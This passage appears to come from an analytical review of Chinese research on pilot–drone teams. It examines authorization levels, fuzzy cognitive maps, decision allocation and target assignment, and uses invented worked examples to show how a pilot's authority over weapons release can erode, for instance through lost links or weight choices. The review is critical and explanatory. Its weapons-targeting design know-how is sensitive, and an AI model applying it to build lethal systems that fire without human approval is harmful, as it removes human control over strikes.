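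The evidence for that explanation is weak. The fully manual group also destroyed more cancelled targets than the intermediate groups, which over-reliance on automatic firing can't explain, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. The effect of workload is better established. The veto group's answers to questions during the test showed the best understanding of what was happening, though that result was only marginally significant. They had more time to watch the screens but still let wrong shots through. The researchers conclude that veto may be unsuitable for weapons, where errors are so serious, and more appropriate for missions such as reconnaissance.

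Luan and colleagues don't list the operator's workload among the factors that change a level, although later Chinese experiments use measured workload to change levels.

### If the link fails

If weapons were set to the veto level when jamming began, the drone could treat the operator's silence as consent and fire without any change in authorization level, unless another rule stopped the countdown. The paper mentions no such rule.

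The paper's description of the protocol says that the authorization level of "some" tasks rises when the link is damaged. The drone then collects information, assesses the situation, plans its tasks and acts without outside help. Later, directly after dividing the tasks between people and drones, the paper adds that the drone executes the plan automatically if the link is interrupted. Neither passage specifies whether "the plan" includes firing.

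A cautious designer could read the passages as covering only navigation, sensors and self-protection. Weapon authorization belongs to the commander and the operator, so a drone that can't contact them would return without firing its missiles. This reading fits the paper's remarks about law and responsibility.

Someone else could reasonably include strikes that people had approved before the link failed. The drone already has a mission list with a weapon plan, and the island's fire direction centre and radars are known targets. The drone could attack them much as a cruise missile continues towards its target after launch. A human would have chosen the targets, but nobody could call off the attack if the situation changed.

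On the broadest reading, a drone that has lost its link can find new targets and attack them. The authors say that the drone normally submits its attack plans and waits, but that without a link it "plans tasks and acts". Taken literally, that removes every wait, including the one for attack plans. It's hard to believe that they intended this for weapons, which are "rarely" even at the veto level, but the text doesn't exclude it.

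The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, issued four years after the Chinese paper, contained a rule that would have settled the matter. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, after a loss of communications, they would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. This rule forbids attacks on new targets but does not rule out completing an approved attack. The department replaced the directive in January 2023 with a new edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

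### Evidence from the test pilots

The researchers compared three ways of running the mission: the flexible arrangement with a level for each task, a highly autonomous one, and one with as much manual control as possible. They write in the discussion of the results that "many" test pilots tried the simulator, but they don't give a number. In the abstract they mention "several operators".

Luan and colleagues report that the three arrangements differed in task times and in measures of performance, but in the discussion they don't explain which did better on which measure, or by how much. The only result with a clear direction is that participants rated the flexible arrangement higher than the other two. From this, the researchers conclude that it is superior, and they call it "optimal" in the abstract.

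That goes too far, because a comparison of three arrangements can at most identify the best of the three, and users preferring one doesn't show that it performs better. The paper calls the simulation "a bit rough" and its proof preliminary. It reports no trial in which the link failed or a weapon request timed out, so the results can't support its rules for those situations.

Other experiments of the period also suggest that no level is best in general. Cummings and Mitchell summarise two American studies by Ruff and colleagues. Asking for consent produced better performance than either manual control or veto in the first study, which the Chinese authors cite, but made no difference in the second. In the busy sessions of Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment, participants performed worst with the version closest to consent, mainly because its warnings about future workload led them to spend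 their time rearranging the schedule.

Setting a different level of automation for each task can also hurt performance. In *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, US Air Force researchers Ruff and Calhoun (2013) describe experiments in which participants assigned tasks to drones and then rerouted them. People finished both jobs faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. A follow-up with a heavier task load again found better performance with similar levels, along with signs that people were acting on false beliefs about what the automation was set to do.

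These experiments involved assigning and routing drones, not firing weapons, but a mistake of that kind would matter more with weapons. An operator who believes that weapons are still set to manual will see no need to answer a request quickly. If the task manager has switched them to veto, the drone will fire if the request is still unanswered when the time runs out.

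## Fuzzy cognitive maps and the pilot who intervenes only sometimes

Luan, Xue and Song gave every task an authorization level, which determined what a drone did if its operator stayed silent. Chen Jun's group at the same university later developed limited intervention, in which the drone makes decisions with a fuzzy cognitive map, a calculation in which a pilot's opinion can be one number among several. The pilot's authority may therefore depend partly on how that calculation is done.

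### How a fuzzy cognitive map works

A fuzzy cognitive map is a diagram of causes and effects that a computer can run. The American engineer Bart Kosko introduced the idea in 1986. Each *concept* in the diagram, such as "threat" or "fuel", has a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). Arrows run from cause to effect, each with a *weight* between −1 and 1. An increase in the cause raises the effect if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Experts usually choose the weights.

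The computer then updates the values in steps. A common rule is

$$A_i(t+1)=f\Big(A_i(t)+\sum_{j} w_{ji}A_j(t)\Big),\qquad f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *A<sub>i</sub>(t)* is the value of concept *i* at step *t* and *w<sub>ji</sub>* is the weight of the arrow from concept *j* to concept *i*. The sum adds up everything that pushes the concept up or down. The function *f* squeezes the result back into the range from 0 to 1.

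Drone engineers used such maps well before Chen's group did. Heiges and McMichael (2003), in *Fuzzy Cognitive Map-Based Hierarchical, Supervisory Mission Controls for UAVs*, built mission controllers whose concepts were actions, events and the motives for actions.

The following three-concept map is invented. *Target value* is how worthwhile a target looks to the drone's sensors, here 0.8. *Objection* is 0 if the pilot says nothing and 1 if the pilot objects. *Attack* starts at 0, and the drone attacks once it passes 0.7. Target value raises attack with a weight of 0.7, and objection lowers it with a weight of −0.6. The first two concepts keep their values throughout, so only attack needs updating. If the pilot says nothing:

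$$A(1)=f(0+0.7\times0.8-0.6\times0)=f(0.56)=0.64$$

$$A(2)=f(0.64+0.56)=f(1.20)=0.77$$

The drone attacks at the second step. If the pilot objects, the sum includes −0.6, and the attack value is *f*(−0.04) = 0.49 at the first step and *f*(0.45) = 0.61 at the second. Further steps raise it to at most 0.65, so the drone never attacks.

| Pilot | Weight of an objection | Attack after step 1 | After step 2 | Eventually | Result |
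|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Any | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 | Attacks |
| Objects | −0.6 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.65 | Doesn't attack |
| Objects | −0.2 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.75 | Attacks |

At a weight of −0.6, the pilot's objection works as a veto and would stop an attack even on a target worth 1. At −0.2, the drone attacks at the same step as if the pilot had said nothing. At −0.5, the pilot would lose the veto only over the targets that the drone rates highest. The pilot can stop an attack on a target worth 0.8 but not on one worth 1, because the attack value then settles at 0.71.

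The threshold of 0.7 is also less strict than it looks. If the pilot is silent, a target value of only 0.25 eventually pushes attack above it. Even with no target, attack climbs to 0.66, because this version of *f* turns a sum of zero into 0.5. A careful designer would notice this and shift the function, but it's easy to miss in a map with dozens of arrows.

Finally, a step has no set length in seconds. The pilot has two steps in which to object, which is 0.2 seconds if the computer makes ten updates a second and ten seconds if each step lasts five.

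### A leader, a follower and three interventions

In *Human/unmanned-aerial-vehicle team collaborative decision-making with limited intervention*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2015) call the crewed aircraft the leader and the drone the follower. They start from three features of such a team: it has a layered structure with decisions spread across it, no single aircraft has all the information, and communication is limited. The leader therefore lacks some of the follower's information and can't count on every order getting through, which is a good reason to let the follower make many decisions itself.

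Chen and colleagues combine two variants of the basic map to build a layered decision model for the follower, which responds to its surroundings as they change. In an agent-based map, separate software agents do parts of the reasoning, so one agent might assess the threat while another compares possible responses. Dynamic maps are meant for situations in which causes and effects change over time.

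The leader has three intervention strategies, which, according to the abstract, apply under different conditions and serve different levels of decision. The abstract doesn't name the strategies or the conditions, but the mathematics suggests some candidates. A pilot could correct an input, for example by cutting a target's value from 0.8 to 0.1 after recognising it as a decoy. In the invented map, attack would then settle at 0.68 and the drone would not attack the decoy. A pilot could also change a weight, which would alter every later decision that uses it, including decisions the pilot hasn't thought about. Or a pilot could overrule the map's output.

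A pilot who may only correct the inputs has less authority than one who may overrule the output, because in the first case the drone still makes its own decision from the corrected inputs. "Three intervention strategies" could include both kinds of intervention, or only the weaker kind.

The condition for intervening matters as much as the method. If the drone requests help when it rates its best two options closely, the pilot can attend to other things until then. But it won't send a request when it rates a wrong option clearly above the rest. If the pilot has to notice problems without a request, the pilot must keep watching the drone, and limited intervention saves less attention than it appears to.

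According to Lv and colleagues, people understand situations well and adapt to new surroundings, but they are less precise than drones, differ from one another and get tired. Drones are precise and consistent but interpret situations poorly. This suggests that a pilot should step in on questions of interpretation, such as whether a radar signal comes from a decoy, and leave the geometry to the software. But if the drone gets such a question wrong, it may not detect any need for the pilot's help.

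Chen and colleagues report that in simulation, the follower adapted to changes in its environment and made full use of its ability to decide. They also report that intervention kept the decisions effective and feasible and lightened the leader's control load. The abstract gives no figures for these results and doesn't identify the scenario or the arrangement used for comparison. In a simulation, giving fewer orders would be enough to lighten the control load, but a pilot might not feel less busy, because watching a drone and deciding not to interfere is also work.

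The group continued with the idea. A review by Zhang and colleagues lists two 2016 conference papers by Chen and various co-authors on "limited intervention collaborative decision-making" for teams of crewed aircraft and drones. One title gives the method as FCM, the fuzzy cognitive map, and the other gives it as VFCM, without explaining the V. The group was evidently trying more than one kind of map, but the titles don't show how the pilot intervenes or who fires.

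### What the drone decides when it decides to attack

In *Autonomous attack decision-making of UCAV based on ABFCM model framework*, Chen, Xu and Gao (2017) design a three-layer system for an unmanned combat aircraft: information processing, decision reasoning and human-machine interaction. They divide the attack decision among agents at different layers, give each agent its own map of causes and effects, and then coordinate the agents' reasoning. The system is meant to use the aircraft's ability to decide and reduce its operator's workload. They conclude from simulation that the model is reasonable and feasible.

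The phrase "autonomous attack decision" could cover at least three decisions. The drone might choose between attacking and some other course, such as evading or continuing to search. It might choose the target, the direction of attack and the weapon. Or it might release the weapon on its own. In the first two cases, a person could still have to approve the shot.

A fuzzy cognitive map is well suited to choosing a course of action. It outputs degrees, so it might give attack 0.77, evade 0.40 and search 0.35, and the drone would take the option with the highest value. Weapons release is an either-or event and usually depends on conditions that don't trade off against each other. For example, a missile shouldn't launch at a target out of range, however valuable the target is. A map that adds up weighted influences handles such conditions badly, because a high value for one condition can compensate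 for a zero for another. This gives some reason to think that "attack" in these models means choosing a course of action, with release coming later. But that inference assumes sensible engineering, and a designer could still connect the attack output to the missile.

Chen, Xu and Gao classify their system as supervisory control, in which a person oversees a machine that does most of the work itself. The system's human-machine interaction layer shows that the operator has some part in the process. The layer might only display the drone's conclusion, or it might hold the attack until somebody approves it. Its name doesn't show which, and neither does the term "supervisory control", because people use it both for systems with permission rules and for systems with vetoes.

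### Silence in the equation

In a limited-intervention team, drones generally carry on when the pilot does nothing. This follows from the idea of limited intervention, since a drone that waited for approval at every step would leave the pilot as busy as before. It may well hold for route changes and search patterns but not for weapons. The 2015 and 2017 abstracts do not include a separate default for firing.

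Whether silence means yes or no depends on how the designer represents the pilot in the map. The invented map has an *objection* concept, and a silent pilot counts as 0, so silence lets the attack go ahead, as under the veto level in the 2008 simulation. Suppose the designer replaces objection with *approval*, gives it a weight of +0.8 and raises the threshold to 0.85. Without approval, attack settles at 0.82 even for a target worth 1, so the drone never attacks. With approval, a target worth 0.8 raises attack to 0.91, and the drone attacks. Both maps use the same update rule, and a pilot looking at either would see three concepts and two arrows.

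If the link is jammed or broken and the software treats a missing message as 0, the drone acts as if the pilot had stayed silent. It attacks under the objection version and holds back under the approval version. But software often keeps the last value it received until a new one arrives. Under the approval version, a pilot might approve an attack, lose the link a moment later, and then see the target drive into a village. The pilot couldn't set approval back to 0, so the drone would be acting on outdated consent. A designer could deal with this by making approval expire after a few seconds.

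In 2015, Chen and colleagues listed communication constraints among the reasons for their design, but their abstract doesn't explain what the follower does with the leader's last instruction when contact breaks off.

Another design from the same university, *Design method of organizational structure for MAVs and UAVs heterogeneous team*, builds adjustable autonomy into the organisation of the whole team and accounts for interaction delays. It evaluates an organisation by its physical resources, its "intelligent" resources, the efficiency of its network, the network's vulnerability and how reliably it carries out tasks. These are reasonable criteria for a team under attack, but a team could do well on all five whether or not a person decided on each shot, so optimising them wouldn't protect the pilot's authority over weapons. If anything, seeking reliability on a poor network would favour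 drones that can finish a task without the pilot's approval.

### What the H in HFCM might stand for

The title of Zhong and colleagues' 2021 paper on "interactive cooperative decision-making" gives the method only as HFCM. The last three letters almost certainly mean fuzzy cognitive map, but the title does not expand the H, and researchers use more than one kind of map that would fit. It could stand for *hierarchical*, with maps stacked in layers, for *hybrid*, with a map joined to some other method, or for *high-order*, with updates that use values from several earlier steps. "Interactive" suggests an exchange between pilot and drone, which goes a little further than a pilot who steps in occasionally. (Zhong's 2016 and 2018 papers deal more directly with who decides and when.)

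The distinction matters because the two kinds of map would treat a pilot's input differently. In a high-order map, a late objection to an attack might take longer to work, because it would have to outweigh several earlier values in favour of attacking. In a hybrid, the pilot's authority would depend on which of the two methods had priority.

A hierarchy can greatly weaken a pilot's objection. This applies to Chen's 2015 design too, because its follower's decision model is explicitly layered. If the pilot's objection enters the invented map one layer higher, the upper map calculates a *mission priority* from the target's value and the objection, using the same weights as before. Priority settles at 0.79 if the pilot is silent and 0.65 if the pilot objects. The lower map then calculates attack from mission priority, with a weight of 0.7.

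| Where the objection enters | Attack if the pilot is silent | Attack if the pilot objects |
|---|---|---|
| Directly into attack | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Into mission priority, one layer up | 0.79 | 0.77 |

With the threshold at 0.7, the same objection at the same weight stops the attack in one design and has almost no effect in the other. Each pass through *f* shrinks differences, so an influence fades as it moves through the layers. A designer who notices this can compensate with larger weights or a steeper function. In a map of this kind, the top is the worst place from which to stop something at the bottom, but a designer might naturally put the pilot there because commanders usually sit at the top of a hierarchy.

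### Who sets the weights

Heiges and McMichael describe autonomy in their controllers as coming from the interplay of the concepts, and as encoded in the structure of the web and the weights. That description is technically fair, but it also raises the main objection to using such a map for decisions about weapons, which is that whoever chooses the weights decides how much influence the pilot has. In the invented map, a weight of −0.6 gives the pilot a veto, while −0.2 reduces it to a suggestion. An expert might quickly settle on either number while thinking about how air combat works, without considering authority at all.

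Designers often average the weights that different experts suggest, which can make this worse. Suppose one expert thinks the pilot must always be able to stop an attack and proposes −0.8, while another thinks the drone should attack good targets regardless and proposes −0.2. The average is −0.5, which lets the pilot stop an attack on a target worth 0.8 but not on one worth 1. Neither expert asked for that rule, and it isn't written down anywhere.

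Expert knowledge is also limited, because pilots have plenty of experience of air combat but very little of fighting alongside armed drones. As late as 2026, Chen, Ding and colleagues wrote in *Operational Paradigm and Intelligent Decision-Making Architecture for Manned–Unmanned Cooperative Air Combat* that the field lacked a systematic analysis of how such teams would fight in typical air engagements. Experts can draw on ordinary air combat to set the weight for the effect of "threat" on "evade", but it helps them less, if at all, in setting weights for how far a drone should defer to a pilot.

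The choice of *f* also affects who may fire, though it would not usually be described that way. In 2015, Chen and colleagues cited a comparison by Tsadiras of maps with on/off, three-valued and smooth functions. In the invented map, an objection weighted at −0.5 protects a target worth 0.8 if the function for attack is smooth. It would not protect the target if the function were on/off, with 1 for any sum above zero, because 0.56 − 0.5 is still positive.

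The main argument for these maps is that people can read them. *Cooperative effect analysis of manned/unmanned aerial vehicle team* (2011), an earlier paper from Northwestern Polytechnical University, argues that a fuzzy cognitive map combines expert knowledge with calculation and shows more directly how a team's effectiveness changes. A readable map could also help a pilot correct a drone's decision by changing one number, whereas a large neural network has no comparable number to change. If the drone turns towards a target, for example, the pilot can in principle see on the map that a target value of 0.8 is behind the decision, recognise the target as a decoy and correct the value.

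Lv and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to whether people can interpret the AI methods that such teams use for perception. They also think people and machines need a picture of the battlefield that both can understand before they can decide together, and find that no complete theory of how to create one exists yet. A fuzzy cognitive map whose concepts have names like "threat" and "target value" is at least a start toward such a picture.

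But a pilot probably couldn't use it in a fight. A map with 12 concepts can have up to 132 arrows, and an agent-based design has several maps. Even in the three-concept example, a reader would have to do the calculations to discover the most important property, that −0.5 fails for the best targets. A display that highlighted the two or three strongest influences on the current decision would be more practical, but it would leave out weak arrows, including any from the pilot, which the pilot would need to know about.

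Readability is worth more before the flight. A reviewer with the map and some time can check whether an objection always works. Attack stays below a threshold *θ* as long as the total push on it, *s*, satisfies

$$s<\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}-\theta$$

For a threshold of 0.7, the right-hand side is 0.147. The most valuable possible target contributes 0.7, so the objection must subtract more than 0.553, and any weight between −0.553 and 0 gives the pilot an incomplete veto. This calculation takes one line, but a real map with loops and layers would need a computer search over many combinations of inputs. That is still much easier than proving the same thing about a large neural network. The ease of checking the veto seems a stronger argument for fuzzy cognitive maps than the one about pilots correcting the drone's reasoning in the air.

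A designer could also keep the pilot's authority over firing out of the weights. The map would calculate how attractive an attack is, and a separate rule would let the drone fire only if that value passed the threshold and the pilot had given a current order to fire. Even a very high target value could not make up for a missing order, and the drone could not shoot if it lost the link. Experts could then disagree about the weights without affecting who controls the weapon. The drone would still make most of the decisions about where to fly, what to look at and which attack to propose.

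## Air Force Engineering University models of who decides and when

Chen Jun's maps build the pilot's opinion into the drone's reasoning. Zhong Yun, Yao Peiyang and colleagues at the Air Force Engineering University started further back, with the question of who should make each decision at all. They came to it through task allocation. In 2013 and 2014, Yao and others published methods for dividing tasks and targets among crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The review by Zhang and colleagues cites two later papers with a different subject:

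- *Decision-making allocation method in manned/unmanned combat aerial vehicle cooperative engagement*, by Zhong, Yao and Sun (2016)
- *Intervention decision-making in MAV/UAV cooperative engagement based on human factors engineering*, by Zhong, Yao, Wan and colleagues (2018)

The first title refers to decisions, where the earlier papers referred to tasks, and the second adds the pilot's limits. The group's map-based model followed in 2021. Neither of the two titles shows whether firing is one of the decisions, or gives the variables, the objective or any cap on the pilot's load. Any method for allocating decisions by optimisation needs variables and an objective, and a cap on the pilot's load matters a great deal for weapons.

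### Two deciders and four decisions

In the following invented example, a pilot and a drone's software have to divide four decisions between them.

| Decision | Pilot's chance of being right | Software's chance of being right | Time the pilot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which detour to take around a radar | 0.80 | 0.90 | 10 seconds |
| Whether an object is a hostile missile battery | 0.90 | 0.60 | 20 seconds |
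| Which drone should attack it | 0.70 | 0.85 | 15 seconds |
| Whether to fire | 0.95 | 0.80 | 15 seconds |

The variable *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the pilot makes decision *i* and 0 if the software does. The designer wants as many correct decisions as possible without exceeding the pilot's available time, *T*:

$$\max \sum_i v_i\big[x_i h_i+(1-x_i)m_i\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i t_i x_i\le T$$

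*h* and *m* are the human's and the machine's chances of being right, *t* is the time the pilot needs, and *v* is the importance of the decision, which starts at 1 for all four decisions.

If time were unlimited, the pilot would identify the battery and decide whether to fire, and the software would do the rest. This scores 3.60 and takes the pilot 35 seconds. If the pilot has only 30 seconds, the best score is 3.45, with the pilot identifying the battery and the software deciding whether to fire. The five-second shortfall moves authority over weapons release from the pilot to the software, although nobody wrote a rule that lets the drone fire.

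A designer could give the firing decision more weight, but the pilot would keep it only if it counted more than twice as much as identification. A safer method is to fix firing at *x* = 1 before the calculation starts. The score then drops to 3.30, because the pilot no longer has time to identify the battery. The pilot approves the shot based on an identification that is right only 60 percent of the time, so by keeping the authority to fire, the pilot loses much of the information needed to use it well. Waiting five more seconds might be better than either arrangement, but the formula does not include that option.

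How often the computer solves the problem also matters. If it does so only once, before takeoff, the designer has to guess how busy the pilot will be. If it solves the problem again every few seconds, using the time the pilot has left, the firing decision can pass to the drone and back several times in one fight. The pilot's workload then triggers each transfer, even though the design contains no explicit workload threshold.

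A lost link amounts to *T* = 0. Without the fixed rule, all four decisions go to the software, including the decision to fire. With the rule, the problem has no solution, because the rule requires someone with no time available to make a decision that takes 15 seconds. The designer then has to add a rule such as "if nobody can decide, hold fire".

### Rating the human against the machine

In *Decision allocation of C2 system based on ULMADM*, Liu, Chen and Kong address such a problem in practice, for the command and control (C2) system of a formation of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. They work at a laboratory in Luoyang, not with Zhong and Yao. They also published in Chinese, as *Decision allocation method of intelligent command and control system based on ULMADM* (2014), in the journal that carried Zhong, Yao and Sun's decision-allocation paper two years later. ULMADM stands for "uncertain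 linguistic multiple attribute decision making", a way to combine expert opinions given as ranges, such as "between normal and a little good".

The designers first list every decision the system has to make. They then use simple rules to assign the easy cases, which are decisions that obviously suit either people or machines, or that policies or regulations restrict. This step is called mandatory allocation. Weapons release could be assigned to a human at this step, before anyone compares abilities, but Liu and colleagues don't mention it. Their only worked example is target clustering, or sorting targets into groups.

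Experts rate how much eight human strengths and eight machine strengths contribute to the remaining decisions, on a scale from −5 to 5. The human strengths include experience, pattern recognition and creativity, and the machine strengths include fast computing and handling several tasks at once. All sixteen are abilities, and none concerns responsibility for mistakes, which is a good reason to deal with firing in the earlier step.

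Weighted averages of the ratings give one range for the human, from *a* to *b*, and another for the machine, from *c* to *d*. The method then estimates the degree to which the human is better:

$$p=1-\frac{d-a}{(b-a)+(d-c)}$$

with results below 0 counting as 0 and those above 1 as 1. The authors use *p* to pick a level of automation on a ten-level scale. At level 4, the system proposes one plan. Level 5 corresponds to permission and level 6 to veto, and at level 10 the system refuses human intervention. The candidate levels are the whole-number part of 10(1 − *p*) and the levels just below and above it.

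For target clustering, the human's range is 1.138 to 2.224 and the machine's is 0.942 to 2.482. Liu and colleagues report that *p* is 0.538, which makes levels 3, 4 and 5 the candidates. However, their formula gives 0.488 for those ranges, which would make the candidates levels 4, 5 and 6. The discrepancy is presumably due to a misprint or a calculation error. It is small, but it determines whether veto (level 6) is an option, because under this formula veto becomes a candidate as soon as the experts rate the machine as highly as the human.

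The formula also compares the two only with each other, so *p* comes out near 0.5 whether both are poor at a decision or both are excellent. The paper includes a diagram that separates these cases, but the formula for choosing levels doesn't use the distinction. If both are poor at deciding whether to fire, that would be a reason not to attack.

Three experts then scored levels 3, 4 and 5 on five criteria. Level 4 won with a priority of 0.409, against 0.296 for level 5 and 0.295 for level 3. The criteria had very different weights:

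| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.351 |
| Reliability | 0.284 |
| Situation awareness | 0.227 |
| System cost | 0.074 |
| Decision-making risk | 0.037 |

Moving the risk score from worst to best changes the total by 0.37, about as much as one step on the workload scale. That may be acceptable for sorting targets into groups, where someone can still correct a mistake, but it would be alarming if a designer reused the weights for weapons release. Combining the experts' scores can also dilute one expert's strong objection, as averaging does in a fuzzy cognitive map, because the method gives the middle opinion about half the weight and the highest and lowest about a quarter each.

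In this method, an expert forecasts the commander's mental workload. Nobody measured how hard a commander worked at level 4, or whether level 5 would have been harder. Liu and colleagues expect designers to revise the allocation as commanders' training and the software improve, but designers set the level before flight, and the method has no procedure for changing it in flight.

### When to ask the pilot

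Allocation assigns each decision to the pilot or the drone in advance, whereas the pilot should intervene in a decision the drone is already making only if the help is worth the delay. Human factors engineering, the study of how people's abilities and limits affect the systems they use, can provide estimates of how long a pilot takes to switch between tasks, how long an answer takes and how often the pilot notices a mistake.

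A simple invented rule has the drone ask for help if

$$e\,c\,L>k(s+r)$$

where *e* is the chance that the drone's plan is wrong, *c* the chance that the pilot would correct it, *L* the loss from a wrong plan and *k* the cost of each second of delay. The pilot needs *s* seconds to turn away from other work and *r* seconds to answer. Suppose that the drone has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the pilot would catch 90 percent of errors, a wrong plan costs 100 points and each second costs one point.

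| Pilot | Time to switch and answer | Expected benefit of asking | Cost of delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly free | 3 + 10 seconds | 18 | 13 | The drone asks |
| Busy | 6 + 16 seconds | 18 | 22 | The drone goes ahead |

This makes sense for detours, but for weapons it would give the pilot the least say when the fighting is most intense. If a drone puts its chance of error at 10 percent when it is really 20 percent, the expected benefit of asking the pilot falls to 9, and the drone doesn't ask even when the pilot is fairly free.

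Three of the six numbers describe the pilot. A researcher can get them by timing pilots in a simulator, or by taking typical values from earlier research or assuming them. The phrase "based on human factors engineering" in the title of the 2018 intervention paper could describe either method. Assumed values make a simulation much less informative, because the simulated pilot then behaves exactly as the software predicts. If the software is set to 13 seconds and real pilots take 22, the request will be well timed in the simulation, but a real drone would have to wait.

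The rule also works only if an answer will arrive. If the link is down, the delay has no fixed end, and the harm from waiting soon outweighs any benefit of asking. A drone applying the rule to weapons would then fire without asking. As with a veto, the drone would need to check the link first and hold fire if it was down.

### Matching drones to targets

The group's best-documented work addresses a more conventional problem, allocating tasks to unmanned combat aircraft under the "limited control" of a crewed one. In *Cooperative Task Allocation Method of MCAV/UCAV Formation*, Zhong, Yao and colleagues (2016) select technical and tactical factors that affect the allocation, build an objective to maximise and add constraints. They solve the problem with an improved ant colony algorithm, which imitates how ants find short routes by following each other's chemical trails.

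Each simulated ant builds a complete allocation. The algorithm picks drones in random order, lists the tasks the constraints allow each one to take, and uses the objective to guide its choice among them. Good allocations leave stronger trails, so later ants are more likely to repeat parts of them. The improved version uses several groups of ants and combines pieces of existing solutions to look for better ones nearby.

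In simulation, Zhong and colleagues found the model reasonable and the algorithm feasible, timely and stable. The abstract doesn't describe a step in which the crewed aircraft approves a task or a shot. It also doesn't define limited control, which could mean that the pilot approves the finished list, approves each attack or only sets the constraints. Nor does it mention whether the algorithm runs again during the mission.

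A textbook version of target assignment shows why the optimiser can work without an approver. If drone *i* has a probability *p<sub>ij</sub>* of destroying target *j*, which is worth *v<sub>j</sub>*, the usual objective is

$$\max\sum_j v_j\Big[1-\prod_i(1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}\Big]$$

where *x<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if drone *i* attacks target *j*. Suppose that each of two drones can attack one target. A radar is worth 10 points and a launcher 6. Drone A would destroy the radar with probability 0.8 and the launcher with probability 0.5, while drone B's chances are 0.6 and 0.4. The best plan sends A to the radar and B to the launcher, for an expected 10.4 points. Nothing in the calculation depends on who approves the shots.

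The pilot's decision can still change which plan is best. If the pilot recognises the radar as a decoy and refuses that attack, B's attack on the launcher is worth only 2.4 points, whereas sending both drones to the launcher is worth 4.2. The computer should therefore solve the problem again after a refusal, with the refusal recorded as a constraint. Without that constraint, the new plan will send a drone to the radar again.

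An earlier paper from the university, *Distributed task allocation method of manned/unmanned combat Agents* (Wan, Yao and Sun, 2013), described a way to update allocations quickly. Groups of aircraft bid together in auctions and prepare their plans beforehand, which reduces the computing needed for each bid. In simulation, a limited number of auctions produced allocations close to the ideal. The method allocates tasks dynamically within a time limit, and its speed could conflict with pilot approval. If an auction takes two seconds and the pilot needs ten to check the result, the aircraft may hold several more auctions before the pilot has finished.

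A year later, Wan, Yao and colleagues (2014) examined target assignment in teams where crewed aircraft control uncrewed ones, in *Distributed cooperative target assignment method of manned combat agents*. That description doesn't establish whether the crew's control covers choosing the target, firing or both.

### A ninth resource

The group also studied how whole teams form and change. *Formation and adjustment of manned/unmanned combat aerial vehicle cooperative engagement system* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2018) lists what each task needs and what each drone can supply across eight kinds of resource. Its simulation has 20 drones in four starting positions.

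The tables show why some tasks need more than one aircraft. The first task requires resources of (5, 2, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The second drone can supply (0, 8, 6, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0) and the fourth (9, 0, 0, 6, 4, 6, 1, 1). Neither has enough alone, but together they can cover the task if their resources can simply be added. The second task needs only 7 of the third resource and 1 of the fifth, which the third drone could supply alone.

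The tables cover tasks, drones and positions, but not a pilot's time or the right to approve an attack. A group of drones can therefore meet the tables' requirements for a task without including anyone who may authorise a shot. The word "adjustment" in the title and the tables' reference to "initial" tasks suggest that groups can change after the mission starts, which makes the omission more important.

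A designer could fix this within the same method by adding a ninth resource for authority over weapons release. Every attack would require one unit of it, and only crewed aircraft would have any, so the algorithm could never form an attack group without a pilot. The amount a pilot has would need to fall as the pilot took on more attacks, or one pilot could end up responsible for 20 drones. It would also have to count as zero for any drone whose link to the pilot had failed.

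*Design method of organizational structure for MAVs and UAVs heterogeneous team* describes a similar arrangement. This Northwestern Polytechnical University design with adjustable autonomy has separate kinds of connection for cooperation, supervisory control and decision-making authorization, so a drone could cooperate with one aircraft while getting its authorization from another. This is a better starting point for dividing authority over weapons than a list of tasks and capabilities, although the abstract doesn't identify which decisions need authorization.

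In *The design and analysis of hierarchical decision-making for manned/unmanned cooperative engagement*, Hu, Yang and Zhang (2015) of Beihang University also treat the pilot's decisions and the drone's separately, within a hierarchy. They simulated three cases to show that the system could carry out its missions. This is a weak test of the hierarchy's rules on authority, because a drone that ignores its pilot might also complete the mission.

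Some Chinese models change the decision-maker during operation. *A hierarchical human-machine-collaborative decision-making method for carrier-based aircraft flight planning*, a recent paper, uses learning software to decide the order of launches, recoveries and servicing jobs on an aircraft carrier. The software takes feedback from a human commander, and a "dynamic switching function" coordinates the software and the commander. In simulations based on a Nimitz-class carrier, the method cut total servicing time by an average of 20.9 percent and waiting time by 31.2 percent compared with other algorithms. These gains can't be credited to the switching alone, because the method also has a new way to set priorities and a new learning algorithm. It doesn't cover weapons release, where a wrong shot would be much more serious than a delayed aircraft on deck.

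A broken command structure is harder to handle. *Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration for Multi-Agent Systems in Dynamic Environments* proposes that combat units then sort themselves into groups, bid for tasks and exchange tasks to improve the result. The method could keep a formation working after it had lost its leader. However, a drone might join a group whose pilot had never seen the drone's target, while still carrying an approval from the previous pilot. If release authority were treated as a ninth resource, the designer could make that approval expire when the group changed. A group with no pilot could then continue to search but not attack.

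## National University of Defense Technology designs for mutual support between human and drones

Methods for allocating decisions usually assign each decision to either a pilot or a drone. Niu Yifeng, Shen Lincheng, Wang Chang and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology have also studied teams in which people and drones help each other. For example, a drone might identify a target while the pilot checks the picture for decoys, or the pilot might choose a route while the drone warns of a radar along it. This is closer to how people work together, but designers still have to specify who decides when the pilot and drone disagree.

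### Equal standing and a shared picture

Niu, Shen and colleagues set out the problems of controlling teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft in *Key scientific problems in cooperation control of unmanned-manned aircraft systems* (2019). Lv and colleagues cite it for three kinds of intelligence that a drone needs to fight alongside a crewed aircraft. Cognitive intelligence lets the drone assess a situation and understand intentions, swarm intelligence lets it coordinate with other drones, and "human-machine hybrid intelligence" lets it cooperate with the crewed aircraft as an equal.

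The Chinese State Council's development plan for AI also lists hybrid intelligence among the key technologies and calls for models that combine the perception and actions of people and machines.

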